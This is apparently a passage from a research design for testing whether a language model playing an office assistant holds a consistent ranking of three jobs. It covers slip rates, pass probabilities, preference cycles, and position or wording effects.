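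| Has circular preferences among three jobs and slips in 1 answer in 10 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The naive test always passes two choosers that don't care about the jobs, and usually fails the one with a real ranking. The full test still passes the chooser with three grades one time in eight. If we also made the rejected jobs worse, that rate would fall to one in 64.

These figures depend on the rate of slips. A model with a real ranking that slipped on 1 answer in 5 would pass the full test only 3% of the time. With 100 answers per pair and a threshold of 70, it would pass about 80% of the time. We should therefore measure the slip rate in a pilot with other jobs and use it to set the number of repetitions before the test begins.

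If the model passes the full test, we can conclude that one ranking explains and predicts its choices among these jobs when it acts as an office assistant. If it often answers "either" when allowed to, the ranking may consist of slight leanings that matter only when it has to choose. If it passes the ranking test but fails on the improved jobs, its answers about particular pairs are stable, but we can't use them to predict what it will choose when a job changes.

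A cycle among settled pairs means that no ranking of the jobs, as we described them, fits the model's usual choices. A model that followed one ranking but slipped on 1 choice in 10 would almost never produce such a cycle. A model that switched between transitive rankings could make each of three circular choices two thirds of the time, and would then settle all three about 8% of the time. But it would make each choice at least 20 times out of 24 only about 0.02% of the time, so switching would be a very weak explanation for that result. Anyone who defended the model's consistency by redescribing the jobs to remove the cycle would have to predict further choices that we could test.

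If some pairs remain unsettled, the combinations of order and wording help show why. If the model keeps picking the job in one position, and also favours that position when a job is paired with itself, we have found a habit and no preference between those jobs. If its answers change with the wording, it may be responding to the length of the descriptions or to the open question about what it would rather do, and further wordings could separate the two. If its answers are evenly split in every combination, it may be indifferent. We can check this by improving each job in turn, because an indifferent model should take whichever one we improve. If it doesn't, it may be choosing at random or switching between characters with opposite tastes. We can't tell which from this design, because it asks only one question per conversation.
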